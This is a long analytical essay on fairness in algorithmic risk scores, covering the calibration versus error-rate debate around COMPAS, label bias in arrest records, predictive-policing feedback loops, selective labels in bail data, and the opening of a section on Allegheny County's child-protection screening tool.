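Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, noticed that nobody had shown that calibrated scores rule out equal error rates in the flags based on those scores. They adjusted the Broward scores so that the scores were calibrated and the flags had equal error rates, with the same threshold for both races.

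A simplified example shows how calibrated scores can produce equal error rates at a single threshold. Suppose a court could flag people so that both groups had an FPR of 45% and an FNR of 28%. At the original base rates, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 51% of flagged white defendants would have a new arrest, as would 35% of unflagged Black defendants and 25% of unflagged white defendants. If each person's score is the new-arrest rate for their group and flag status, the four scores are calibrated, and a 50% threshold for everyone reproduces the equal error rates. The theorem still holds, because the average score among people without a new arrest is 47% for Black defendants and 36% for white defendants.

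But the equality depends on the threshold. If a judge moved it to 55%, the court would flag only Black defendants. Reich and Vijaykumar offer a variant that works for a range of thresholds but loses some accuracy. Their method also needs a score that predicts well enough in both groups, and it is partly random, so two people with identical records can get different scores.

**Near equality.** Officials rarely need two rates to match exactly. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that meeting their conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but "nearly" is vague. Smola and Smola have a formula that quantifies the gaps for a calibrated score. The gap in base rates, multiplied by the sum of one group's two average errors, *x* and 1 − *y*, equals a weighted average of the gaps in the two balance conditions. For groups A and B, using group A's errors, that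 is 0.15 × (0.29 + 0.44), or 11 points, and the actual gaps are 12 and 8 points. Halving the score's errors in group A would halve the weighted average.

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It counts the arithmetically possible combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV, and finds many in which two groups differ by no more than five points on each measure, so long as their base rates differ by less than 20 points. Such combinations exist for Broward, where the base rates differ by 12 points. If the white defendants' figures stayed the same, Black defendants could have an FPR of 28%, an FNR of 53% and a PPV of 64%. The score would then miss 53% of the Black defendants who went on to be arrested, up from 28%.

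The same team also looked for acceptable lists of people to flag in five real datasets. For a Ukrainian mathematics exam, where the base rates were 40% for rural students and 28% for urban students, they found acceptable lists of almost any length. For the Ukrainian-language exam, where the rates were 11% for boys and 4% for girls, they found none, although the gap between the groups was only about half as large. The identity helps explain this because it depends on the odds, which differ by a factor of 1.7 in mathematics and 2.7 in Ukrainian.

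Bell and colleagues picked their lists knowing who had the outcome, so their results show that a fair list exists but not that any real predictor could produce it. A tolerance of five points can also allow large relative differences when errors are rare. False positive rates of 6% and 2% would pass, although one is three times the other.

### What the theorem does not show

Everything above takes the recorded outcome as given. Kleinberg and colleagues say they make no assumption about where the data come from, so their algebra is the same whether a base rate reflects who gets caught or who offends. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the measured base rates are wrong, and the error rates may be too.

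The theorem does not fix the size of the gap either. ProPublica's follow-up article, headlined "Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say", is easy to misread on this point. Some imbalance is inevitable for a calibrated, imperfect score when base rates differ, but false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants are not. If COMPAS had a PPV of 80% and a false negative rate of 28% (its actual rate for Black defendants) for both races, its false positive rates would be 19% and 12%. The Black rate would still be 1.6 times the white rate, but far fewer people of either race would be wrongly flagged. Pleiss and colleagues similarly conclude that the most meaningful improvement to COMPAS would be better prediction for Black defendants, through more data or more informative inputs.

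A score can be calibrated and still plainly unfair. If Broward had dropped the questionnaire and given every Black defendant a score of 51% and every white defendant a score of 39%, their groups' base rates in the original data, both scores would have been perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 50%, the court would have flagged every Black defendant and no white ones. Which of the fairness conditions matters morally is a separate dispute.

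## Which kind of equality a fair score owes

Most of the philosophical debate is about the two properties that ProPublica and Northpointe disputed in Broward County. One camp holds that people with the same outcome should have had the same chance of being flagged, which is the idea behind error-rate balance. The other holds that people who pose the same risk should get the same score and face the same threshold. Some more recent critics think both camps are judging the wrong thing.

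### The case for equal error rates

The argument for error-rate balance is that a defendant who will not be arrested again has done nothing to deserve being flagged as high risk, whatever his race. A fair court would therefore give every such defendant the same chance of being flagged. A group's false positive rate measures that chance, so the rates should be equal across groups.

The last step is the weak one. In Broward, 45% of the Black defendants with no new arrest had a score of 5 or more, but that figure averages people in very different positions. In ProPublica's own model, the chance of such a score was about 26% for a man with no prior offenses and 57% for an otherwise similar man with five.

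Robert Long rejects error-rate balance, and Lippert-Rasmussen's *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* sets out his argument premise by premise. COMPAS does not use race, so a white defendant with the same answers would have got the same score as a Black one. The Black defendant therefore has no reason to wish he belonged to the group with the lower false positive rate. Long infers that the defendant has no complaint about the procedure, and that unequal error rates alone do not make a procedure unfair.

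The comparison with a white defendant who gave the same answers is questionable. Lippert-Rasmussen notes that if the man had been born white, he would probably have had a better education, a safer neighborhood and a better job, and so would have given different answers. Long can reply that this injustice is in society and not in the scoring. That reply is fair, but it narrows his conclusion, because a court might still do wrong by basing decisions on scores that reflect that injustice.

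The problem with comparing error rates across groups is called inframarginality. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, traces the idea to Ian Ayres's work on police practices and credits Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel with bringing it into the debate over algorithms. On their view, detecting bias requires looking at marginal cases, the people right at the threshold. If the least risky person the court flags in group A is as risky as the least risky person it flags in group B, the court has held both groups to the same standard. False positive rates also count people far from the threshold, so they change with the mix of risk levels in each group.

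Suppose police start arresting more people from group A for trivial offenses, adding 250 low scorers to the table of 1,000 defendants, 25 of whom will have a new arrest. Nobody's score changes, and the threshold stays the same. But group A's false positive rate drops from 18% to 10% (54 of 525), close to group B's 8%, and its false negative rate rises from 37% to 44% (99 of 225), the same as group B's. By the standard of error-rate balance, the court has become much fairer to group A, although the only change is that police arrested 250 more of its members.

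Goel also warns, in a talk abstract quoted in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. This could happen, for example, if a court equalized the rates by releasing riskier defendants from one group, and their victims mostly belonged to the same group.

One possible way around inframarginality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Beigang, is to compare only people who are alike in everything except race. Matching would remove most of the conflict between error-rate balance and calibration, but someone has to decide what to match on. If Black and white defendants differ in income and neighborhood partly because of discrimination, matching on them assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

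### Errors as a guide to action

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, gives a different reason to attend to errors. She argues that officials need predictive values to know what to believe about a person, but that fairness mostly concerns what officials do, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In one of her examples, a mother finds a live bat in her house. Infection is very unlikely, but the pediatrician recommends rabies shots for the baby because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John of the crime but find him liable in a civil suit, where the law treats the two possible mistakes as about equally bad.

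Both examples show that belief alone does not settle what to do, but neither shows that belief is irrelevant. The doctor would almost certainly not have recommended the shots if the chance of infection had been one in ten billion. The juror's 75% confidence is useful only if she is right about 75% of the time when she feels that sure. If she were right 95% of the time when she felt that sure about a white defendant and 60% of the time about a Black one, she would be applying two standards of proof without knowing it. A court makes the same mistake if it applies one threshold to a score that corresponds to different probabilities for two groups.

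Hellman's own proposal starts from the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. A court that applied his ratio to white defendants and a harsher one to Black defendants would be unfair, so she compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. In the corrected Broward data, COMPAS made about two false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and about one among white defendants.

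But an unequal balance between false alarms and misses does not prove that anyone weighed the errors differently. The court in the table used one threshold, and so took one view of how bad each error is, yet it made 0.73 false alarms per miss in group A and 0.55 in group B. Hellman accepts this, and treats a difference in the balance as a reason to suspect unfairness and look for its source, which might be skewed records or a score that adds to an earlier injustice.

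### People, coins and rooms

Unlike the theorem about base rates, Hedden's objection to error-rate balance applies even when base rates are equal. He imagines a population in which everyone gets a random coin and then a random place in one of two rooms. Each coin has a label stating its true chance of landing heads. The obvious way to predict who will flip heads is to use the label as the score and predict heads whenever it is above 0.5. Nobody could do better, and the method ignores the rooms.

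For simplicity, Hedden supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labeled 0.75, 8 labeled 0.125 | 10 labeled 0.6, 10 labeled 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score, people who flip heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
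| Average score, people who flip tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The rooms are unequal on ten of the eleven fairness measures that Hedden collected from the literature, and only calibration holds. He argues that because the method is perfectly fair, none of the ten conditions it violates can be necessary for fairness. The cause of the inequality is again inframarginality, since the coins in Room 1 are fairly clear cases and those in Room 2 are close calls.

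The coin example leaves open whether calibration is necessary for fairness. Hedden argues briefly and separately that it is, because if one score meant different chances in two groups, using it would amount to treating people differently because of their group.

Several philosophers have replied that the example leaves out what matters. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarizes a paper in which she, Eleonora Viganò and colleagues argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness conditions. Hedden concedes that race, unlike a room, has a history of oppression and affects the facts that go into a score. He thinks this does not weaken his argument, because one counterexample is enough to show that a condition is not necessary.

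The hardest difference to dismiss seems to be that a coin's label contains everything there is to know about its chances, while a risk score is based only on the information an agency chose to collect. Because the labels are complete, the extra errors in Room 2 are nobody's fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. Grant adds that poor people who would repay a loan or stay out of jail often have fewer ways to show it. The coin example can't be used to test either claim, because nobody can improve its labels.

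Lily Hu criticizes calibration itself. A score that means the same for Black and white people may not mean the same for men and women, or for the other groups to which each person belongs, and only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for all of them. COMPAS scores, for example, meant roughly the same for Black and white defendants but not for men and women. A defender of calibration could require it only for socially important groups, but sex is surely one of them, and choosing the groups is a moral judgment that the coin example does not support.

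Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, defends a criterion close to calibration. He argues that a procedure does not discriminate if its predictive values are equal across demographic groups. He treats complaints about heavy burdens on individuals, or about an unjust distribution overall, as a separate matter of distributive justice. The separation is useful, but the criterion is harder to defend than Hedden's. Under it, the coin method would count as discriminatory because its positive predictive values are 75% and 60%. So would the court in the table, because flagging middle scorers as well as high scorers makes the values slightly unequal, even though everyone with the same risk gets the same treatment.

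### A calibrated score in bad faith

Calibration is also easy to satisfy dishonestly. Suppose an official wants to jail more members of group A and fewer of group B, and the rule is to flag anyone with a score above 50%. For group A, the official drops the question that separates middle scorers from high scorers. Those 320 people now share a score of 57%, because 182 of them will be arrested again, and the court flags them all. For group B, as in the hypothetical Broward scores, the official drops every question and gives everyone the base rate of 25%, so the court flags none of them. Both sets of scores are calibrated and the same threshold applies to everybody, yet the false positive rate is 46% for group A and zero for group B.

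An audit of error rates would catch this, but an audit of calibration would not. Goel likewise says that calibration offers "little guarantee that decisions are equitable". Hedden can reply that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, which may also require a score to ignore race and its proxies. That requirement would rule out the official's trick, which deliberately treats the groups differently, but it would not stop an agency from collecting facts that are much more informative about one group than another.

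### Adjusting scores to equalize errors

Lippert-Rasmussen defends adjusting scores, at least in principle, by comparing courts with employers. In his example, 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Past discrimination has kept women from getting the necessary experience, so only 20 of the women are qualified, compared with 180 of the men. A hiring committee judges everyone without regard to sex and is right 90% of the time about both qualified and unqualified applicants. It approves 162 qualified and 32 unqualified men, along with 18 qualified and 48 unqualified women. Both error rates are 10% for both sexes, but 84% of the approved men are qualified, compared with 27% of the approved women.

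Researchers usually test for bias in hiring by sending employers identical applications under male and female names, and this committee would pass that test. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would call it unbiased, and would not think fairness required rejecting more of the approved women so that approval meant the same for both sexes. He considers whether unequal meaning might be unfair in sentencing but not in hiring because courts use software, impose harms instead of benefits, rely on group statistics or act for the state, but he finds none of these reasons convincing. He concludes that a score can lack calibration without being unfair if the groups' base rates differ.

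The example depends on every unqualified applicant having exactly a 10% chance of approval, which makes the group's error rate equal to each individual's risk of error. The two are not equal in Broward. Treating them as equal is a reasonable simplification when the task is to detect something already true, such as whether an applicant has a skill or a patient has a disease. When the task is to forecast arrest, there is no fact yet to detect, only people with higher and lower chances of arrest. The case for error-rate balance is therefore stronger for a diagnostic test or a face match than for a bail score.

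The example also differs from the remedy. The committee's error rates are equal because it ignores sex, whereas a court would have to take race into account to make COMPAS's error rates equal. Lippert-Rasmussen strengthens his case by applying Long's argument to calibration. He argues that a rejected, unqualified man would have had the same 10% chance of approval as a woman, so such a man has no complaint either. But if Long's argument works, unequal error rates give nobody a complaint, and it is hard to see what an adjustment would repair. The example supports the claim that breaking calibration need not be unfair, but that is not a reason to break it. Lippert-Rasmussen himself does not recommend adjustments in American courts, where crime prevention and political legitimacy also count.

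Long rejects error-rate balance but offers a better reason for group thresholds. He argues that where an error does more harm to one group than another, the threshold should reflect it. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm in group B, the court should flag anyone there whose chance of arrest is above one third, which means middle and high scorers. If group A is poorer and wrongly imposed bail does its members twice as much harm, the two errors are equally bad in group A, and the threshold there is one half. These thresholds nearly equalized the false positive rates in the earlier example, but here the reason for them is the difference in harm, which would no longer apply if the harms were equal.

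### Judging the decision instead of the score

Narayanan (2026) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that statistics about a score settle very little, because what happens to people depends on the whole system around the score, including the agency, its staff and the society in which they work. He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in Broward. That finding would leave open whether a court may lock people up for crimes they have not committed, whether defendants can challenge their scores, and what detention does to their neighborhoods.

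Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, bases part of his case on the movement's record. He finds few instances where attention to bias led to an adequate remedy. One is Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener with a gender bias. More often the tool did not work for anyone, or the people it was used to judge had no way to appeal. Vendors of hiring software could advertise their bias audits while avoiding independent checks of whether their products predicted job performance.

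Narayanan regards error-rate balance as a useful diagnostic that can reveal a discriminatory system, but objects to treating it as a target, so "category error" overstates his conclusion. His argument is strongest on thresholds. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Respondents thought even short stays so harmful that Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool could identify people who warrant detention. Narayanan concedes that other methods might give different answers. But if Stevenson and Mayson are right, courts should not detain anyone based on a score, and the question of how to distribute false alarms does not arise.

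Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that the standard behind the usual measures allows unequal treatment as long as it tracks the outcome the decision maker cares about. He imagines a company that promotes whoever an algorithm expects to add most to profits. It passes over a Black woman because she is likely to have children and a Black man because he is likely to care for elderly relatives. An economist testifies that the system is unbiased because it maximizes profits. Kasy would judge the system by how promotion affects people's income and status, giving extra weight to those who are worse off.

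He also proves that gaps in error rates and predictive values shrink toward zero as decisions approach the decision maker's ideal, so the measures would not conflict if prediction were perfect. COMPAS, which misclassified about a third of defendants, is far from perfect. But the proof illustrates his main complaint, that even a flawless score, which would satisfy both calibration and error-rate balance, would still send more of group A to jail.

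Kasy's alternative also has difficulties. Someone has to decide whose welfare counts and how much, and a bail decision must count the welfare of possible victims as well as defendants. The approach needs evidence of how different treatments affect similar people. A strict threshold produces no such evidence, because everyone with the same facts gets the same treatment.

### What each position would change

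Hedden, Hellman, Lippert-Rasmussen and Narayanan all accept that unequal error rates can signal a problem and so give a reason to investigate. Most of those who defend a particular fairness measure also favor better information, because a score that separates people more sharply makes fewer errors in every group. Hellman would even use race to decide which other facts to count, since a fact such as housing instability might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones. She thinks American law allows this more often than designers assume.

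The policies differ in how they treat the middle scorers in the table, who have a 40% chance of a new arrest. A court that uses one threshold flags all of them or none, while a court that equalizes false positive rates flags only those in group B. Hedden would leave the score alone, but his argument is about predictions rather than decisions, so the court could set different thresholds without contradicting him. He would prefer to address the inequality elsewhere if possible, through criminal justice reform or the tax system.

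When a flag brings help, critics of the whole debate advise agencies to look at how they share out places and how many they fund. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) analyzes agencies that rank people by need and serve them from the top until the money runs out. Even if everyone in the same category has the same chance of help, one group's chance can become many times another's as places grow scarce. Reserving a share of the places for each category avoids the sharp cutoff. Narayanan points to work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under some conditions, an agency does more good by spending less on prediction and more on places. For the school with 100 tutors and 325 future dropouts, that could mean a cruder score and more tutors.

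## When the recorded outcome is itself skewed

Every error rate and predictive value so far is based on the assumption that the record shows what actually happened. If a Broward defendant sold drugs for two years without being caught, ProPublica counted him as someone who did not reoffend, and as a false alarm if COMPAS had flagged him.

Label bias is a gap between groups in how well the recorded outcome (the "label" a model learns to predict, in machine-learning terms) tracks what the agency cares about. The offenses police miss would matter less if police missed them equally often in every group. Suppose 1,000 people live in Northside and 1,000 in Southside, and 300 people in each will commit an offense in the next two years. Police patrol Northside heavily and arrest half of its offenders, but only 30% of Southside's. The records show 150 people with an arrest in Northside and 90 in Southside,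 or base rates of 15% and 9%. A risk score perfectly calibrated to arrests would therefore be 1.67 times as high, on average, for Northside residents, although the two groups offend equally often.

More data would not help, because a larger sample from the same police force would only bring the estimates closer to 15% and 9%. If police caught 40% of offenders in both places, the recorded base rates would both be 12%, both too low by the same amount. The damage therefore depends on whether police catch offenders in one group more often than in another.

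### How well arrests track offending

No complete count of crimes exists, so researchers compare arrests with surveys in which people report their own offenses, surveys of victims, and police records of offenses, whether or not they led to an arrest. How closely arrests match these sources varies a great deal by type of crime.

The gap between arrests and offending is clearest for offenses that police find by looking for them. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) describes a Seattle study by Beckett and colleagues that compared arrests for delivering drugs with survey data and field observation. Police resources were concentrated in certain areas, and Black people who delivered drugs were arrested at a higher rate than white people who did the same. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018), a dissertation on police data, cites work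 by Golub and colleagues on New York, where police in the 1990s moved their enforcement against public marijuana possession from transit and tourist areas toward public housing projects in Brooklyn and Queens. Arrests rose 21-fold, from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, mostly in Black and Latino neighborhoods, and marijuana smoking is very unlikely to have risen that much.

Violence is different because police usually learn of it from victims. Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein found that the racial makeup of people arrested for violence roughly matches victims' descriptions of offenders. Findings like this led many researchers to treat arrests for violence as the fairest available test of a risk score.

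Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined that assumption with police files from 16 states for 2007 to 2016. They kept about 3.5 million violent incidents with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white, and counted how many ended in an arrest:

| Offense | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
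| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |

The difference is small for murder and rape but large for robbery and assault, where it runs in the opposite direction from the evidence on drug offenses. A tool trained on robbery arrests would tend to underestimate Black offenders' risk compared with white offenders'.

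Much of the difference comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, the arrest rate was 54% and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but about half of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender happened in Memphis, compared with 5% of those with a white offender. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that arrest rates are lower where more offenders are Black because police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or because residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them.

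These files cover only crimes that police knew about. In 2019, victims reported about two in five violent crimes to the police, and researchers disagree about which victims report most. Isaac cites a study in which non-white victims were much less likely to report, while Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that reporting is generally higher when the victim is Black.

The Broward outcome counted drug arrests alongside arrests for robbery and assault, so its base rates of 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants could overstate or understate the real difference in offending. The drug evidence suggests that they overstate it, while the robbery figures suggest that they understate it. The arrest data cannot show which effect is larger.

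### When more information makes a score worse

Most criminal-justice tools also use past arrests as an input, and this can make an informative fact misleading. If police catch half of all offenses in Northside and 30% in Southside, two prior arrests point to about four offenses by a Northside man and nearly seven by a Southside man. The Southside man is probably the more active offender. But a model that predicts arrests and uses home neighborhood as an input may well give the Northside man a higher risk score, because police are more likely to catch him if he offends again.

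Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turned this into a rule that designers should drop an input if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, it is associated with more arrests but less offending, or the reverse. In their simulation, a model that used neighborhood always predicted arrests better than one that did not, but it predicted offending worse when neighborhood had little real effect on behavior. The rule supports the Public Safety Assessment's omission of geography only if where people live has little effect on how they behave. Designers have to assume this without checking it, because nobody has a record of all the offenses people commit.

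### Sending police where the records point

Label bias can grow over time if a forecast also decides where police look for crime. PredPol, a program that professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, released in 2011, divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet and lists the ones that officers should patrol on each shift. Its method comes from the study of earthquake aftershocks. The predicted rate of crime in a box at time *t* is

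λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here μ is the box's background rate, and the sum covers the crimes police have already recorded there, at times *tᵢ*. Each recorded crime adds a total of θ further crimes to the forecast, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. The model uses the type, place and time of recorded crimes, but not race.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the published algorithm on Oakland's police records of drug crime. They chose drug crime because they could compare the records with a second source, a national health survey. They applied the survey's rates of drug use to a synthetic population that matched the census to estimate how many users lived in each part of the city. Users were spread widely across Oakland, but the police records clustered in West Oakland and Fruitvale, where most residents have low incomes and are not white. The algorithm reproduced these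 clusters and, by Isaac's account, would have targeted Black residents for patrols at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac then assumed that patrols might discover extra crime in the boxes the algorithm picked, the predicted odds of crime in those boxes rose further above the rest.

PredPol's defenders objected that the company did not forecast drug crime and that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum replied to both points in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit where she worked. She wrote that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, which she thought more likely than dealing to happen near home, and that the growth in the simulation did not depend on the survey estimates. The study was still a simulation, and Oakland's police turned predictive policing down, according to the headline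 of Motherboard's *Minority Retort*.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed mathematically why the forecasts drift. Their simplest model has one officer, two areas called here East and West, and an urn of balls marked with the areas' names. The mix of balls represents the crime on record. Each day has three steps:

1. Someone draws a ball at random, notes the name and puts the ball back. The officer patrols that area.
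2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, a new ball with that area's name goes into the urn.

In a good system, each area's share of the balls would end up matching its share of crime. Suppose first that the areas have equal crime, but old records start the urn with 60 East balls and 40 West. As patrols continue, the share of East balls settles at a random value that averages 60%, so the officer never learns that the areas have equal crime.

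Suppose the crime rate is 10% in East and 11% in West. In proportion to crime, West should get 52% of the patrols. But if West already has 60% of the balls, the chance that the next new ball is West's is (0.60 × 0.11)/(0.60 × 0.11 + 0.40 × 0.10), or 62%. Whatever West's current share of the balls, its expected share of new ones is higher, so its share keeps climbing, and in the long run the officer goes only to West.

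Crimes that residents report slow this process, because they enter the records no matter where the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives West 54% of the patrols, close to its share of the crime. The error grows with the difference in crime. If West had three times as much crime as East, it would get 82% of the patrols instead of 75%.

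The proposed remedy is to discard some of the crimes that patrols discover. If the system sends police to an area 90% of the time, it should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and keep every reported crime. In simulations with the Oakland data, this brought both the urn model's and PredPol's forecasts close to the survey-based rates. But the remedy assumes that an officer who visits an area finds crime at its true rate. If officers overlook more crime in one place than another, the corrected forecasts will still reflect that difference. The model also leaves out deterrence, which is the main reason police departments buy such software.

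### What PredPol did in the field

The Markup (2021), a nonprofit news organization, analyzed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had made for 38 American cities and counties and left exposed online. The areas with the most predictions had a higher share of Black and Latino residents than their jurisdictions overall. In 20 of the 38 places, most white residents lived in areas with no predictions or fewer than the median. The same was true of most Black residents in four places and most Latino residents in seven.

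The Markup could not show a feedback loop. In the eleven departments that supplied arrest data, the arrest rate in a targeted area was the same on days with and without a prediction. Nearly all the departments refused to say how officers had responded to predictions, so the patrols may have had no effect on arrests or may never have happened.

The figures also do not show how much of the pattern was error. An area can have many predictions because police watch it closely or because it has many crimes. PredPol's chief executive used the second explanation to defend the company's refusal to adopt a more even version of the algorithm, which he said would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates". The company's founders had studied that version in a paper on Indianapolis. They estimated that the standard algorithm would give Latino residents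 two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and found that evening this out made the forecasts less accurate. But they tested accuracy against recorded crime, so they could not tell whether the more even version was worse at predicting crime itself or only the records of it. The evidence for unequal targeting is strong, but the runaway loop has been shown only in simulations.

### Defendants whose outcomes nobody sees

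An outcome can also be missing. Bail scores are built from the records of defendants whom judges released, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a hearing and has little chance of a new arrest. This gap is called the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, but the judge detains 40 who seem dangerous at the hearing. Of those 40, 24 would be arrested again if released. Of the 60 the judge releases, 12 are arrested again. The risk for this record is 20% when calculated from the released defendants alone, but 36% for all 100. If judges detain Black and white defendants on different grounds, the size of this error will differ by race.

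In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) addressed the missing data using 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, which the courts had assigned almost at random to 268 bail judges. They asked how often an algorithm would recommend release for Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, meaning whether they would miss court or be arrested again if released.

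The method starts from an imaginary judge who releases everybody. Since cases reach judges almost at random, this judge's defendants would resemble everyone else's, and every outcome would be visible. No judge does this, but New York's judges varied widely in the share of defendants they released. Arnold and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the people that judge released, separately by race, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that if everyone were released, the misconduct rate would be 35% for white defendants and 44% for Black defendants, compared with 27% and 34% among those actually released. They used the same method to estimate how misconduct and the algorithm's recommendations overlapped. The method is weakest over the last stretch of the trend line, because no judges have release rates that high.

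The algorithm did not use race. Arnold and colleagues set its threshold to release 73% of defendants, the same share that the city's judges released. It recommended release 7.9 percentage points less often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same misconduct potential. This difference accounted for about three quarters of the total racial gap in its recommendations.

Most of the difference was among defendants who would have gone on to commit misconduct. The algorithm would have released an estimated 65% of the white defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants. Among defendants who would not have committed misconduct, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The main complaint here is therefore leniency toward white defendants, whereas in Broward it was false alarms for Black defendants.

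Selective labels mattered little for this measurement. When Arnold and colleagues repeated the calculation using only released defendants, as a less careful audit would, the gap was just 1.2 points smaller. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), they found that correcting for the missing outcomes made a score about 12% more accurate, measured by average squared error, but barely changed the racial gap. The gap came from the inputs, since Black defendants were, for example, more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same misconduct potential.

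Whether this amounts to discrimination depends on the argument over error rates, because the measure averages the gaps in two error rates. Robert Long would say that it shows different mixes of risk, not unfair treatment. The study also does not correct for label bias. It still counts an arrest as misconduct, so its estimate of the arrests that detained people would have had includes any skew from policing.

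### When a skewed score passes

A score that predicted arrests perfectly would flag exactly the 150 Northside residents and 90 Southside residents whom police go on to arrest. An auditor with the arrest records would find perfect calibration and no false alarms or misses in either place. Yet the score would flag half of Northside's offenders and only 30% of Southside's, and no test that uses arrests as the outcome could detect this.

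Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to measure how much such tests miss. They calculated four risk scores, including two from the Public Safety Assessment, for 10,000 people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. When they matched Black and white people of similar age, sex and arrest history, the Black people's scores were higher by 0.5 to 2.8% of each scale's range, which looks close to fair. They then used national surveys to estimate how many offenses had not led to an arrest, added simulated offenses to people's records, and matched on those fuller records. The gap grew to between 4.5 and 11%. These larger figures are uncertain because they apply national detection rates to one Texas county, and arrest rates can differ by a factor of two between cities in the same state.

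Correcting a score with the same skewed records can make it more biased. Suppose a tool predicts robbery arrests, and its designers lower Black defendants' scores until their false positive rate matches that of white defendants. If police catch Black robbers less often than white robbers, as in the files that Fogliato and colleagues studied, the scores already understated Black defendants' offending, and the adjustment lowers them further. For drug offenses, the same adjustment could bring the scores closer to actual offending. Fogliato and colleagues concluded that these police files are not enough on their own to work out the right correction. The files leave out crimes that police never heard of, contain little information about why a known offense led to no arrest, and do not identify offenders, so they cannot be used to track a person's offending over time.

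Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that no technical fix can remove such biases, and calls on governments to ban risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security. The evidence on arrests supports the claim about technical fixes for tools that combine all offenses. The support is weaker for a tool that predicts only the most serious violence, where police arrest Black and white offenders at similar rates. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, blame careless construction, including the choice of an outcome that poorly represents what judges want to achieve. Choosing an outcome is hardest when the agency's own decision creates the record, as when a child-protection tool predicts whether caseworkers will place a child in foster care.

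## Child-protection screening: unequal data and unequal scrutiny

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Auditors found that the tool puts Black households in its highest-risk group far more often than other households, but a later study found that the county's treatment of Black and white children became more equal after it adopted the tool.

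### How the tool works

Suppose a teacher calls the child-abuse hotline because a boy keeps coming to school hungry and dirty. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse, but the county can choose which reports of neglect to follow up, and these make up about 85% of the total. A screener notes what the teacher says, looks up the family in the county's data warehouse, which links records from many public agencies, and then runs the tool. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) describe the steps that follow in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*.

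The tool collects data on everyone in the report, including the other children in the home, the parents and the alleged perpetrator. The data cover earlier reports to the agency, court cases, jail, juvenile probation, birth records and, in some versions, mental-health treatment and public benefits. A regression model uses these data, but not race, to estimate the chance that a court will remove each child from home within two years if the county investigates.

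The developers ranked children in past data by this estimate and divided the ranking into twenty equal groups. A score of 20 means that a child's estimated chance of removal is in the top 5%. Courts remove fewer than half of the children with that score.

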